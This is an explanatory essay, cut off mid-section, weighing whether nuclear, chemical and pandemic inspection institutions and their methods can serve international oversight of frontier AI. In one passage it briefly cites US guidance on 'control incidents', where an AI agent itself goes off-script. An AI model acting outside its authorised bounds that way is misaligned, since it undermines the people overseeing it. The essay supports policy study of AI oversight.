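# Nuclear and pandemic institutions as an asset for AI governance

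## What is the argument, and what does "institutional capacity" mean?

Since 1945 governments have built institutions to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. They have also built institutions to detect and contain epidemics, some of them before 1945. The two fields now have inspectors, treaty bodies, export-licensing offices, hotlines and public-health laboratories. Governments turned to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, much more recently, and some of the people trying to govern it have looked to the older fields for help. They hope to find institutional capacity there, which means the legal powers, organisations, equipment, trained people and working habits that let states act together on a danger.

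The argument for counting that capacity as an asset for AI governance has five steps.

1. Work on nuclear weapons and pandemics builds institutional capacity.
2. Governing advanced AI needs capacity of a similar sort.
3. Some of the older capacity transfers, so that people can use it on AI although they built it for something else.
4. Building the same capacity from nothing would take longer than the time available.
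5. So nuclear and pandemic work is worth more than its direct benefit in wars and epidemics averted.

The extra value in step 5 is the spillover, which is the benefit to AI governance from money or effort spent on nuclear or pandemic work.

This argument has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that some nuclear or pandemic capacity is useful for AI governance, and one good example is enough to establish it. The strong version is that this usefulness justifies continued funding of the older work. Establishing that requires an estimate of how large the spillover is, a comparison with spending the same money on AI governance directly, and some reason to think the capacity would decay without the funding. Accepting Step 5 as written doesn't require accepting the strong version, because any spillover above zero makes the step true.

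### Where the premises are open to doubt

Few people would dispute premise 1. Premise 2 looks plausible once someone lists what AI governance would involve, as the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, did in a September 2026 appeal. According to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), they want companies to test models before deployment and accept independent audits, and governments to set up joint reporting of serious incidents. They also want UN members to work towards an institution that could set standards, bring states together when AI systems reach certain capability thresholds, and help with verification (checking whether parties keep an agreement). Much of that list could also describe the control of reactors or chemical plants. But the likeness holds only at a high level of description.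 A nuclear inspector weighs and measures material, whereas someone evaluating an AI model has to work out what software might do in circumstances nobody has tried yet.

In November 2026, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, gave a reason to doubt premise 3. He said that power is moving from states to a small number of companies and individuals, and that the institutions states created after the Second World War are "today not adequately equipped" for the shift (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). Those institutions mostly deal with governments, but private firms build frontier AI.

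Premise 4 depends on how long institutions take to build and how much time there is to build them for AI. Nobody knows how much time there is, but the nuclear record gives a range of four to about sixteen years for building them. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and it came into being in 1957. Gabriel Accascina, a former UN Development Program official, treats those four years as the period that set the institutional structure for the next seventy. But the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which obliged most states to accept the agency's inspections, came into force only in 1970, so an inspection system with wide legal reach took about sixteen years.

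A short deadline also lowers the direct value of the older work. Suppose, for illustration, that nuclear war has a 0.5% chance of breaking out each year, independently of earlier years. Over fifty years, the chance is 1 − 0.995^50, or about 22%. Over fifteen years, it is about 7%. If transformative AI (AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did) arrives in fifteen years and remakes the situation, nuclear work can reduce only that 7% risk beforehand. Someone who expects AI soon therefore has the most reason to accept premise 4 but the least reason to fund nuclear work for its own sake, so much of the case for funding it has to depend on the spillover.

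The calculation assumes a clean break when the AI arrives, which is doubtful. States and religions survived the industrial revolution, and some of what people did before it still mattered afterwards. Work aimed at longer timelines also cannot always be put off without losing something, as the research organisation Forethought points out in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*. They list an AI safety ecosystem in China among the things that look more valuable on longer timelines, partly because it would probably take so long to build. The same is plausibly true of an experienced inspectorate.

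Premise 4 may also make the wrong comparison, because without nuclear and pandemic capacity, AI governance would not necessarily start from nothing. On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation. As the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains, the agencies built these practices on existing guidance from cybersecurity, which already had its own response procedures and vocabulary. They still needed a new definition, because a computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident, whereas the AI system is the source of what they call a control incident.

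### Four kinds of capacity

Some kinds of capacity travel better than others, which is the main reason to separate them.

An inspector from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the legal power to enter a uranium enrichment plant because the state has signed an agreement granting it. Legal powers can also come from national laws such as export controls, which require a licence to send listed goods, software or knowledge abroad. States developed these controls largely for weapons and their ingredients. Accascina recounts how a US export-control suspension in 2026 took the most capable model of the developer Anthropic offline for everyone. Two weeks later the Commerce Department authorised its release to roughly a hundred American institutions. This older kind of legal power worked quickly on an AI model, but Accascina complains that a single national government made both decisions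 for users everywhere.

Organisations and equipment are the most visible part of capacity, such as the global network of stations that detects nuclear tests. The network's equipment is specialised. A seismometer can detect an underground explosion on another continent but not a company training a model in a data centre. The organisation that runs the network, including its secretariat, budget and arrangements for sharing data among governments that distrust one another, is less specific to nuclear testing.

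Institutional capacity also includes people and their know-how. An inspector with twenty years' experience can tell a bookkeeping error from a hidden stockpile, and knows how to raise an awkward finding with a host government. Manuals record only some of this knowledge. Forethought makes a related point about AI researchers, that a community formed around short AI timelines could move on to other problems if timelines turn out to be longer. Nuclear specialists may not be able to change subject as easily, since much of what they know concerns fissile material.

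Habits and channels of communication are the kind of institutional capacity that is hardest to budget for. They include the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 and the routine notifications that diplomats call confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that lower the risk of misreading a rival. Three analysts at the Institute for Security and Technology, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), claim in the full title of *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". The institute works on AI in nuclear command systems and on a resilient communications network for preventing conflict, so the idea comes from people involved in both the nuclear and AI fields.

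### The bodies that hold it

States founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957 to promote the peaceful use of nuclear energy and to check that it is not used for weapons programmes. Its safeguards use declarations, measurements and inspections to detect the diversion of nuclear material. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, while the five nuclear powers the treaty recognises admit inspectors only to civil sites they choose to offer.

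The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), also in Vienna, runs more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories that look for seismic waves, sound and radioactive traces from nuclear explosions. The treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force, because several of the 44 states that must ratify it have not. The CTBTO therefore still works as a preparatory commission and cannot yet carry out the on-site inspections the treaty provides for.

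The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, has overseen the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997. Its inspectors watched states destroy their declared stockpiles until the work ended in 2023. They also visit civilian chemical plants, so the OPCW comes closest of these bodies to routinely inspecting a private industry.

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency since 1948, coordinates the international response to epidemics. The International Health Regulations require a government to notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that may become an international emergency. The WHO needs that government's consent to send investigators.

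In the supplier groups, exporting states agree on lists of sensitive goods, which each member then controls under its own law. The groups have no treaty and no inspectors. The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear items, the Australia Group covers chemical and biological ones, and the Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and goods with both civil and military uses.

### How capacity moves, and when it only seems to

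Transfer means using capacity built for one danger on another. States can do this by extending a body's mandate, the tasks and powers that its founding treaty or statute gives it. The whole organisation, including its staff, can then work on the new danger. But the members have to agree, and if they need to amend a treaty, that can take years. A tight deadline is therefore a problem for extending a mandate for much the same reason that it is a problem for building a new body.

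They can also use a body's design as a template without changing the body itself. Anews reported that Støre compared his proposed institution to the IAEA, and people who call for an "IAEA for AI" usually mean something like this. Copying may carry over very little. Accascina relies heavily on the IAEA as a precedent, but the small evaluation unit he proposes would take nothing from the nuclear field except the example. It would use assets the UN already owns, such as its International Computing Centre, and the laboratories would be invited to extend their existing voluntary agreements to it.

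People can also change jobs. A safeguards inspector can join an AI institute within months and without a treaty amendment, but can't bring along the legal powers or the equipment.

The choice of route matters to the strong version of the argument. A template costs almost nothing to keep. The IAEA's statute is public and would remain so if the agency closed, although it helps to have someone who remembers why the drafters wrote it as they did. Extending a mandate requires a working body, and moving people requires that someone has kept training them, so these are the routes that could give a funder a reason to keep paying.

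An analogy alone does not transfer capacity. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, which the headline of ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) described as "nuclear-hotline-style". The official statements that the article quotes contain only the phrase "bilateral communication channel". Capacity would transfer if the two governments ran the channel over an existing military line or gave it to officers who already staff one. They have at least an opportunity to do this, since they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

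Accascina's appeal to the 1950s is also an analogy. He reasons that because two rival powers came to prefer that each could see what the other was doing, two others might too. They might, but the inspections that followed were mainly of other countries, and spending more on nuclear inspection today would not strengthen his inference.

### What AI governance has now

Britain's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart test frontier models before release under voluntary agreements with the major laboratories. The US centre, until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).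 The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Of the four kinds of capacity, the United States therefore has an organisation and some people, but little funding or legal power.

The UN General Assembly passed a resolution in August 2025 that set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to Fudan University's account of the two mechanisms. The panel has 40 experts who serve independently of any government or company, according to the United Nations. It reported in July 2026, when governments met in Geneva for the first Dialogue. Its main warning, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, was that current safeguards (meaning protections of any kind, not the IAEA's system) cannot keep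 pace with AI's growing capabilities. At the launch, Guterres stressed that the report was preliminary and told governments not to wait for more (United Nations, 2026). Such a panel can tell governments what the evidence is, but it cannot inspect laboratories.

Several groups of states have asked for something stronger. Diario de Pernambuco's *Grupo de países quer criar um órgão de supervisão global da IA* (2026) reported that the Norwegian-Finnish appeal had 22 signatories in late September, without the United States, China, Britain, France or Italy. By November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed it, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. At the summit in Bridgetown on 23 November, Guterres asked states to develop a common framework within a year, with independent testing of advanced models and cross-border reporting of serious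 incidents. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had already said that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. Gill also said that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, which supports premise 2 rather well. The summit's closing declaration was a political appeal without firm funding, and Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

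Washington and Beijing have preferred to deal with each other directly. Their incident channel still lacked detail in mid-November, when *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* (The Straits Times) quoted an investor asking what would count as an incident and who would be at each end. On 20 November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), but nobody has announced a way to verify compliance.

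No international body inspects AI developers. Accascina lists what is missing: a multilateral staff able to examine a laboratory's work, an arrangement for evaluating training runs, and shared infrastructure for reporting incidents across borders. Companies in the United States and China do most of the frontier development, and he concedes that neither country shows much willingness to let outsiders in.

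## Has capacity built for one danger been used for another?

People who write about AI governance borrow a great deal from nuclear history. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that do so explicitly, on subjects from international institutions to domestic safety rules. Governments' responses to earlier dangers are the best evidence on whether working capacity can be transferred as well as ideas. For decades, governments have moved inspectors, procedures and treaty language between arms-control regimes, though mostly from one kind of weapon to another similar one.

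### An inspectorate that kept acquiring treaties

In December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each country would send inspectors to watch the other destroy its missiles, but the United States had no agency to do this. On 15 January 1988 Reagan ordered the Pentagon to create one. The first 40 staff of the On-Site Inspection Agency (OSIA) reported for work on 8 February (Willford 1997, *A Brief History of the On-Site Inspection Agency*). The first American team landed in Moscow on 1 July. By 29 August, US inspectors had carried out 133 inspections of Soviet missile sites, according to a chronology hosted by the Federation of American Scientists.

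The United States went from a presidential order to a working inspectorate in five and a half months. OSIA was a new organisation, but many of its people already had the skills it needed, so its speed is weak evidence against the premise that building capacity from nothing takes too long. Some of its first officers had served in the units that operated the banned American missiles. Others had been attachés in Moscow or had helped negotiate the treaty in Geneva. The first director, Roland Lajoie, spoke Russian and had run the US military liaison mission in Berlin, according to the official history on the Federation of American Scientists site, and many of the sergeants were trained Russian linguists. Congress seems to have seen how much depended on those skills, because it wrote into law that OSIA was the body best suited to keep a database of people able to take part in inspections.

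It also helped that the job was well defined. Missiles are large and easy to count, and the negotiators had already settled which sites the teams could visit and which airports they had to land at.

In May 1990 President George H. W. Bush told OSIA to prepare for several other agreements, including the Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty, which would limit tanks, artillery and aircraft, and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which would cut long-range nuclear weapons. None of the agreements was yet in force, even though two of them, on underground nuclear tests, dated from 1974 and 1976. In June 1990 the American and Soviet presidents signed new protocols to these two treaties that allowed on-site inspection and seismic measurement (see the Federation of American Scientists' *Epilogue*), and both treaties came into force that December. The INF inspections may have helped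 by showing each government that it could tolerate the other's officers on its bases, but relations were improving so quickly in 1990 that it is hard to credit any one cause.

OSIA had to expand to take on the new work, growing from 241 people at the end of 1990 to 517 a year later and more than 840 by the end of 1996. The CFE Treaty accounted for much of the growth because it had 22 original signatories and six official languages. The existing staff contributed experience. They ran about 100 mock inspections in Europe before the treaty took effect, and carried out their first real one, at Buy in Russia, two days after it did.

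Two missile factories allow an unusually clear comparison of old capacity with new. On 12 January 1995 OSIA began round-the-clock monitoring under START at Votkinsk in Russia and at Pavlohrad in Ukraine. American inspectors had lived at Votkinsk since 1988 under the INF Treaty, and the same detachment took on the second treaty. OSIA had no such presence at Pavlohrad, so it sent 26 people and flew in more than 140,000 pounds of equipment and supplies, which trucks carried to the site. Ukraine also disputed how long the treaty allowed the monitoring to last, and after a summit in Kyiv the Americans agreed to leave on 31 May, less than five months after they arrived. The existing presence at Votkinsk saved a great deal of freight, but the trouble at Pavlohrad was mostly the disagreement over one paragraph of the treaty, which more equipment would not have settled.

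Some of OSIA's other jobs had little to do with arms control. General Colin Powell picked it to distribute emergency food and medicine in the former Soviet Union because it had linguists and experience of working there. Its teams were there in early 1992, within three weeks of being asked. In the first phase, 38 people delivered over 2,200 tons of supplies to 25 cities. In late 1994 four OSIA staff joined a 31-person American team that secretly removed about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from Kazakhstan. They handled logistics and translation, while staff from the Department of Energy and its contractor packed the uranium. In both cases OSIA's staff were useful for their knowledge of the region rather than their knowledge of missiles.

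Inspectors also taught their methods to others. Before the CFE Treaty began, a group under Edward Ifft, an OSIA deputy director, briefed officials in seven former Soviet republics on how inspections worked, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In 1996 British, French, German and American inspectors trained more than 30 people from the former warring parties in Bosnia, whose new arms-control agreement was a smaller version of the CFE Treaty. From 1992 OSIA also helped defence contractors prepare for foreign inspectors while protecting their trade secrets, which is perhaps the part of its work most like inspecting an AI company.

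The Pentagon merged OSIA with other offices into the Defense Threat Reduction Agency on 1 October 1998. On-site inspection became one of the new agency's eight directorates, the Arms Control Association reported at the time. According to the Federation of American Scientists, deputy defense secretary John Hamre described OSIA's treaty work as "root stock" onto which he would graft the programme for securing former Soviet weapons.

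OSIA is good evidence that an inspectorate can take on new treaties, but weaker evidence for the transfer that AI governance would need. One government owned the agency, so a president could widen its tasks by directive without any foreign state's agreement. Nearly all the new work concerned the same armed forces in the same countries. The fullest account of the agency's record comes from its own history office, which had little reason to dwell on what went badly.

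### How the chemical inspectors differ from the nuclear ones

International bodies cannot give themselves new tasks so easily, and they have mostly borrowed designs from one another. The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best example, because its drafters could draw on the nuclear agency's safeguards. States signed it in January 1993 after more than twelve years of talks in Geneva.

The OPCW's inspection system kept the basic arrangement of the IAEA's. Under both systems, a state declares what it has, sets up a national office to deal with inspectors, and then lets them check the declaration on site. The OPCW is also organized like the IAEA, with a conference of all members, a smaller council that takes most decisions, and a technical staff under a director-general.

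But the drafters of the chemical convention changed much of the nuclear model. A state that joins the NPT must negotiate a separate safeguards agreement before inspectors can come, and North Korea, which joined in 1985, had none in force until 1992. The chemical drafters put the inspection rules in an annex to the convention, so a state accepts them by joining. They applied the same rules to every member, including the United States and Russia, whereas the NPT exempts five nuclear powers. Nuclear inspectors can try to account for every significant quantity of plutonium, but the chemical industry handles too many substances in too many plants for that. The drafters instead sorted chemicals into three lists by danger and commercial use, and set lighter checks for the more ordinary ones.

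The largest departure was the challenge inspection. Any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory, and that member cannot refuse. The OPCW's council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within twelve hours. To make this tolerable, the drafters added "managed access", which lets the host cover up equipment, log off computers or admit inspectors to a random selection of rooms, as long as it still finds some way to answer their concern. Governments had tried out inspections at their own chemical plants before agreeing to the rules, and industry representatives had helped shape them. On paper, the challenge inspection was more intrusive than anything the IAEA then had, but no state demanded one in the convention's first 25 years.

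The drafters of the 1996 nuclear test ban went through a similar process. Some delegations wanted to give the work to the IAEA, but the negotiators chose a separate organisation, put it in Vienna, where the IAEA already was, and gave it much the same set of organs as the OPCW. But they reversed the voting rule for inspections. At least 30 of the council's 51 members must vote for an inspection, so a state under suspicion needs far fewer supporters to block one than it would at the OPCW. The monitoring network grew out of the work of an international group of seismologists, who had been meeting since 1976 to work out how states might share data on suspected explosions. The group had run three large technical trials by the time the treaty opened for signature, and the test-ban organisation inherited its methods and some of its people.

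In each case, the negotiators readily agreed to reuse an existing organisational structure but fought over what powers to grant. Negotiations over an "IAEA for AI" could run into the same conflict.

### Iraq and the repair of nuclear safeguards

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and during the 1980s IAEA inspectors visited its declared nuclear material about twice a year without finding anything wrong. After the Gulf War, UN Security Council Resolution 687 of 3 April 1991 required Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction and gave inspectors access to any site they chose. The IAEA's first team arrived in mid-May, and within a few months inspectors had uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium and design a bomb. Part of it had run at Tuwaitha, in buildings close to the ones the IAEA had been inspecting.

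Inspections began six weeks after the resolution, which is very fast, partly because some of the capacity already existed. The IAEA had staff who understood enrichment, and governments lent others. OSIA gave the UN commission that handled Iraq's other weapons linguists, weapons experts and support for surveillance flights. The other reason was that Iraq had just lost a war and could not refuse.

The IAEA then had to fix its ordinary inspection system for states that hadn't lost a war. The old inspections mainly checked that declared material stayed where it should be, so a government could pass them while running a second programme elsewhere. In 1993 the agency began a review called Programme 93+2 because it was meant to finish in two years, but it took four. In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved the model Additional Protocol, which asks states for much wider declarations and gives inspectors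 short-notice access to more places. That December, Australia became the first state to bring one into force.

The danger was the same before and after, so this was more a repair of existing capacity than a transfer to a new use. But the Additional Protocol did borrow from the chemical convention, which came four years earlier. It lets a state arrange "managed access" to protect commercial secrets, and both the term and the method came from that convention. The chemical negotiators had adapted a nuclear model, and the nuclear agency then adopted one of their changes.

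The drafters could not carry over the freedom that inspectors had in Iraq. The protocol is voluntary, and a state without one still has only the older safeguards. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?* that the nuclear regime ended up with the instruments states would agree to rather than the most foolproof ones available. She thinks history offers lessons for AI but no blueprints. The Iraq case mostly supports her, and it also shows that inspectors learned what was wrong with their system only after it had failed in public.

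### The protocol that collapsed

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectors. In 1991 its members asked a group of experts whether verification was technically feasible. The experts examined 21 possible measures, and in January 1995 governments began negotiating a legally binding protocol.

The negotiators had a template in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which was two years old and which many of the diplomats in Geneva had worked on. Their draft would have required declarations from important laboratories and vaccine plants, visits to check them, and investigations of suspected violations, all under a new organisation modelled fairly closely on the OPCW. In the spring of 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, circulated a compromise text of about 200 pages. On 25 July the United States rejected it and said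 that no redrafting would help. The other governments could in principle have continued without the United States, but chose not to. In December the review conference broke up after the Americans proposed ending the negotiators' mandate.

People still disagree about why. The United States argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and commercial secrets. Cheating is technically hard to detect. A nuclear programme needs tonnes of material and large plants, but a few vials of a pathogen can grow into a stockpile in days, and the fermenters that make a vaccine can also make a weapon. Declared quantities therefore reveal very little. AI poses the same problem, because anyone with a copy of a model can make another.

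Supporters of the protocol replied that no inspection system catches every cheat, and that regular visits would at least make cheating riskier and more expensive. They also pointed to political causes: the American drug industry disliked the visits, a new administration was sceptical of arms control, and several developing countries wanted to use the talks to weaken Western export controls. I don't think the record settles which cause mattered most, but it does show that a tested template, experienced negotiators and more than six years of talks were not enough.

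A little of the effort was reused. Tóth headed the test-ban organisation in Vienna from 2005 to 2013, and brought his experience of the failed inspectorate to a body that was still being built. The biological convention got a support office of three people in 2006, while the OPCW has several hundred staff.

### How long it took

Whether existing capacity saves time depends heavily on the starting date used. The table below measures the time both from the first serious proposal or the opening of talks, and from the date when the parties agreed a text.

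| Inspection power | Proposal or talks | Text agreed | First inspection | Time from proposal | Time from agreed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA, first safeguards | Dec 1953 | Oct 1956 | 1962 | about 8 years | over 5 years |
| OSIA, INF Treaty | Nov 1981 | Dec 1987 | Jul 1988 | 6 years 8 months | 7 months |
| OSIA, CFE Treaty | Mar 1989 | Nov 1990 | Jul 1992 | 3 years 4 months | 20 months |
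| OSIA, START | Jun 1982 | Jul 1991 | Jan 1995 | 12 years 7 months | 3 years 5 months |
| IAEA in Iraq | Apr 1991 | Apr 1991 | May 1991 | 6 weeks | 6 weeks |
| OPCW | 1980 | Jan 1993 | Jun 1997 | about 17 years | 4 years 5 months |
| IAEA, Additional Protocol | 1993 | May 1997 | Dec 1997 (first state bound) | about 4 years | 7 months |
| Test-ban on-site inspections | Jan 1994 | Sep 1996 | none | – | – |
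| Biological weapons protocol | Jan 1995 | never | none | – | – |

The starting dates are debatable. Röhrlich counts from the end of the Second World War, by which count the nuclear agency took more than a decade to set up.

OSIA was much slower to start inspections under START than under the INF Treaty, when it was brand new, so experienced staff were not what made inspections start quickly. Ratification caused the delay. The Soviet Union broke up five months after START was signed, leaving nuclear weapons in four successor states, and the treaty could not take effect until Ukraine had joined the NPT as a non-nuclear state. The Office of the Historian dates the treaty's entry into force to 5 December 1994, and monitoring started 38 days later.

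The other treaties follow the same pattern. INF inspections began 30 days after the treaty came into force, and CFE inspections began two days after that treaty took provisional effect. The OPCW had to wait for 65 states to ratify, and then sent out its first inspectors within about six weeks. In all four cases, governments used the long political delay to hire, train and rehearse, so inspectors were ready soon after the law allowed inspections.

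This weakens the claim that AI governance doesn't have time to build its own capacity. If an AI treaty took several years to negotiate and ratify, an inspectorate could be recruited in the meantime, provided someone paid for it before the treaty was certain. Existing capacity matters more when the politics change suddenly, as they did over Iraq. An AI accident serious enough to frighten Washington and Beijing into an agreement might cause a similarly sudden change, and people who already knew how to inspect a reluctant host would then help a great deal.

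### What researchers have counted

Case studies of arms control are few, so it is worth looking at larger samples, even though most come from other fields.

Copying treaty text is common, at least in trade. Allee and Elsig (2015), in *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied-and-Pasted?*, compared 211 English-language bilateral trade agreements signed from 1954 to 2009. For each agreement, they used text-matching software to find the earlier one that shared the most wording with it, counting any run of at least five identical words. The median agreement took 69% of its text from a single predecessor. Two agreements that Albania signed in 2003, with Bosnia and with Moldova, were 99% the same. An agreement between Canada and Peru included lists headed "Schedule of Colombia", because Canada was negotiating with Colombia at the time. Requiring whole sentences to match lowered the average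 overlap by only about ten percentage points.

The abstract of the final version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied and Pasted?* (2019), adds that copying is most common among governments with little capacity of their own and among powerful states that want to spread their rules. In AI negotiations, a small foreign ministry will probably copy whatever text exists, and the United States or China may bring its own template.

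But the trade evidence mostly shows reuse between very similar agreements. In the most heavily copied pairs, one country was nearly always reusing its own earlier agreement on the same subject. Applying a uranium inspection regime to software would be a much larger change. The figures also measure only copied text, so they don't show whether anyone had the capacity to carry out the clauses after copying them.

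States may even copy a design for reasons unrelated to whether it works. Clark and Pratt examined about 10,000 economic treaties from 1944 to 2015 and found that drafters were most likely to imitate liberal agreements when they needed to look legitimate to Western audiences. In their experiment, officials at major economic organisations saw a new institution as less of a threat, and were more willing to cooperate with it, if it imitated an existing one. Making an AI body look like the IAEA may therefore reassure the people who have to work with it. The findings are also a reason not to treat the popularity of the IAEA model as a sign that it fits.

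Whole organisations are less alike than trade agreements. *Explaining the Similarity of Regional Organizations* tracks the institutional designs of regional bodies over 70 years and finds that their similarity has stayed constant at a fairly low level. Similarity should have risen if borrowing were steadily making institutions more alike. The trade results may differ because negotiators readily copy clauses but still bargain over who controls the organisation, as happened with the chemical and test-ban treaties.

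People who already work for international bodies often help create new ones. In *The Making of Global Governance*, the political scientist Tana Johnson examined a random sample of 180 intergovernmental organisations and found that existing international staff had helped design 65% of them. Before 1945 states did all the designing themselves, but from the 1950s on staff helped design between about 55% and 80% of new organisations. Her main example is the UN's climate panel. Staff at the UN Environment Programme proposed a climate body in 1985 and the United States opposed it, but within two years the Reagan administration was sponsoring one.

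Her measure is generous, since it counts anything from supplying information or hosting a conference to designing the whole thing. More importantly, Johnson expects the theory to hold less well for "high politics", meaning matters that bear directly on a state's security or survival, and for small groups of capable states that can manage without help. Only 13% of her sample dealt with high politics alone. Frontier AI seems to fall under both exceptions, because Washington and Beijing treat it as a security matter and neither lacks technical expertise. International staff might therefore have much influence over a UN body for sharing AI incident reports but very little over an agreement to limit training runs.

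In *Institutional Choice and Global Commerce* (2013), Joseph Jupille, Walter Mattli and Duncan Snidal assume that governments have limited time and information and settle for a solution that is good enough. They argue that governments first use the institution they already have. If that fails, governments look for another existing one, then try to change one, and build a new one only when these easier options have proved unsatisfactory. The theory is based on the history of trade and commercial rules, but it fits nuclear safeguards after 1991 quite well, because states amended the system they had. It also fits OSIA, since nothing suitable existed for the INF Treaty and later treaties reused the agency.

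If this theory is right, some capacity built for other dangers will very likely be used for AI. US agencies have already adapted cybersecurity guidance for AI incidents. But the theory also implies that states often reuse an institution because it already exists, so frequent reuse doesn't show that the reused institutions were well suited to their new work.

Emanuel Adler's 1992 article *The Emergence of Cooperation* examines a kind of capacity that text-matching can't detect. It describes a group of American scientists and strategists, many of them at the RAND Corporation, Harvard and MIT, who from the late 1950s developed the idea that two enemies could make each other safer by limiting certain weapons. Some of them joined the Kennedy administration. They also presented the idea to Soviet scientists in private meetings, and Adler argues that this helped make the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty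 of 1972 possible.

The members of that group had trained in other fields, as physicists, economists and mathematicians. They produced a new body of expertise in perhaps five years, although a treaty based on it took longer. This can support either side of the funding argument, because the community of experts was valuable but formed quickly once clever people thought the problem was urgent. Adler's example is also a single case in which cooperation did come about, so we cannot infer from it how often such groups form and achieve nothing.

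### What the successes have in common

In the successful cases, governments had already decided they wanted inspections or had the power to impose them. The INF Treaty followed a thaw between Reagan and Gorbachev, and the Iraq inspections followed a war. Inspectors also moved between fairly similar jobs, counting or measuring physical things at known sites. When the job changed much, as it did from nuclear to chemical plants, redesigning the method took years. Capacity has rarely been used for very different jobs, and people tend to cite the same examples. Nigeria used its polio teams against Ebola in 2014, and the American centre that exchanges nuclear notifications with Moscow now also has a channel for cyber warnings.

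That scarcity could mean that distant transfers seldom work, or that few people have tried them. It is hard to tell which from the historical record, because failed attempts leave far fewer documents than successful ones, which produce organisations that keep their own histories.

An invented example shows how much this can distort the success rate. Suppose governments attempted twenty transfers and five worked, and historians can find all five successes but only three of the fifteen failures. They would see a success rate of 63% across those eight cases, when the true rate was 25%. The large-sample studies have the same problem. Allee and Elsig compared agreements that states had signed, and Johnson sampled organisations that came into being, though she also looks at some failed proposals in her case studies.

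The biological protocol is well documented because governments spent more than six years on it in public. Other failures are much more obscure. In 1978 France proposed an international agency that would use satellites to verify arms agreements. UN experts judged it technically feasible, but the superpowers opposed it and nobody built it. A closer parallel is the UN commission that took over the search for Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and missiles in 1999, which trained several hundred experts from dozens of countries. In 2006 an independent commission under Hans Blix, who had led the UN commission, recommended that the Security Council keep a small standing inspectorate of that kind for use elsewhere, but the Council shut the UN commission down in June 2007.

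## Can nuclear inspection methods check an AI agreement?

An inspectorate for AI would need a method as well as trained people, and its advocates usually have the IAEA's method in mind. The agency reports that it carried out more than 3,000 field checks in 2024, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. Most of this work is a kind of bookkeeping, which should help in applying it to AI, since computer chips are easier to count than plutonium. But counting chips would not show whether those at their declared location were being used to train a forbidden model.

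### How safeguards work

A state under safeguards declares which of its facilities hold nuclear material and submits an itemised list for each one, giving the material's type, quantity, form and exact location. Operators divide their plants into "material balance areas", zones in which they can measure everything that enters, leaves or stays. They keep accounts for each zone, and the state sends them to the IAEA.

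Even a false declaration helps inspectors, because a government that has to report the contents of every building must lie in detail to hide anything, and detailed lies are easier to catch, as Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*.

Inspectors then visit and compare the accounts with the material. Much of this work is simple, such as counting containers and tipping them to judge their weight, though inspectors also use radiation detectors and send samples to laboratories. A state might empty a few containers, so inspectors make quick, rough measurements of many. It might instead skim a little from every container, so they also measure a random sample precisely. Between visits they rely on cameras and tamper-evident seals, so they don't need to remeasure containers that nobody has opened since the last visit.

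The accounts have to satisfy one equation:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

The part in brackets is the stock expected from the records, and the closing stock is what people measured on site. For whole items, such as fuel assemblies, the IAEA expects the difference to be zero and investigates if it isn't. For powders, liquids and gases, the difference is almost never exactly zero, because every measurement has some error.

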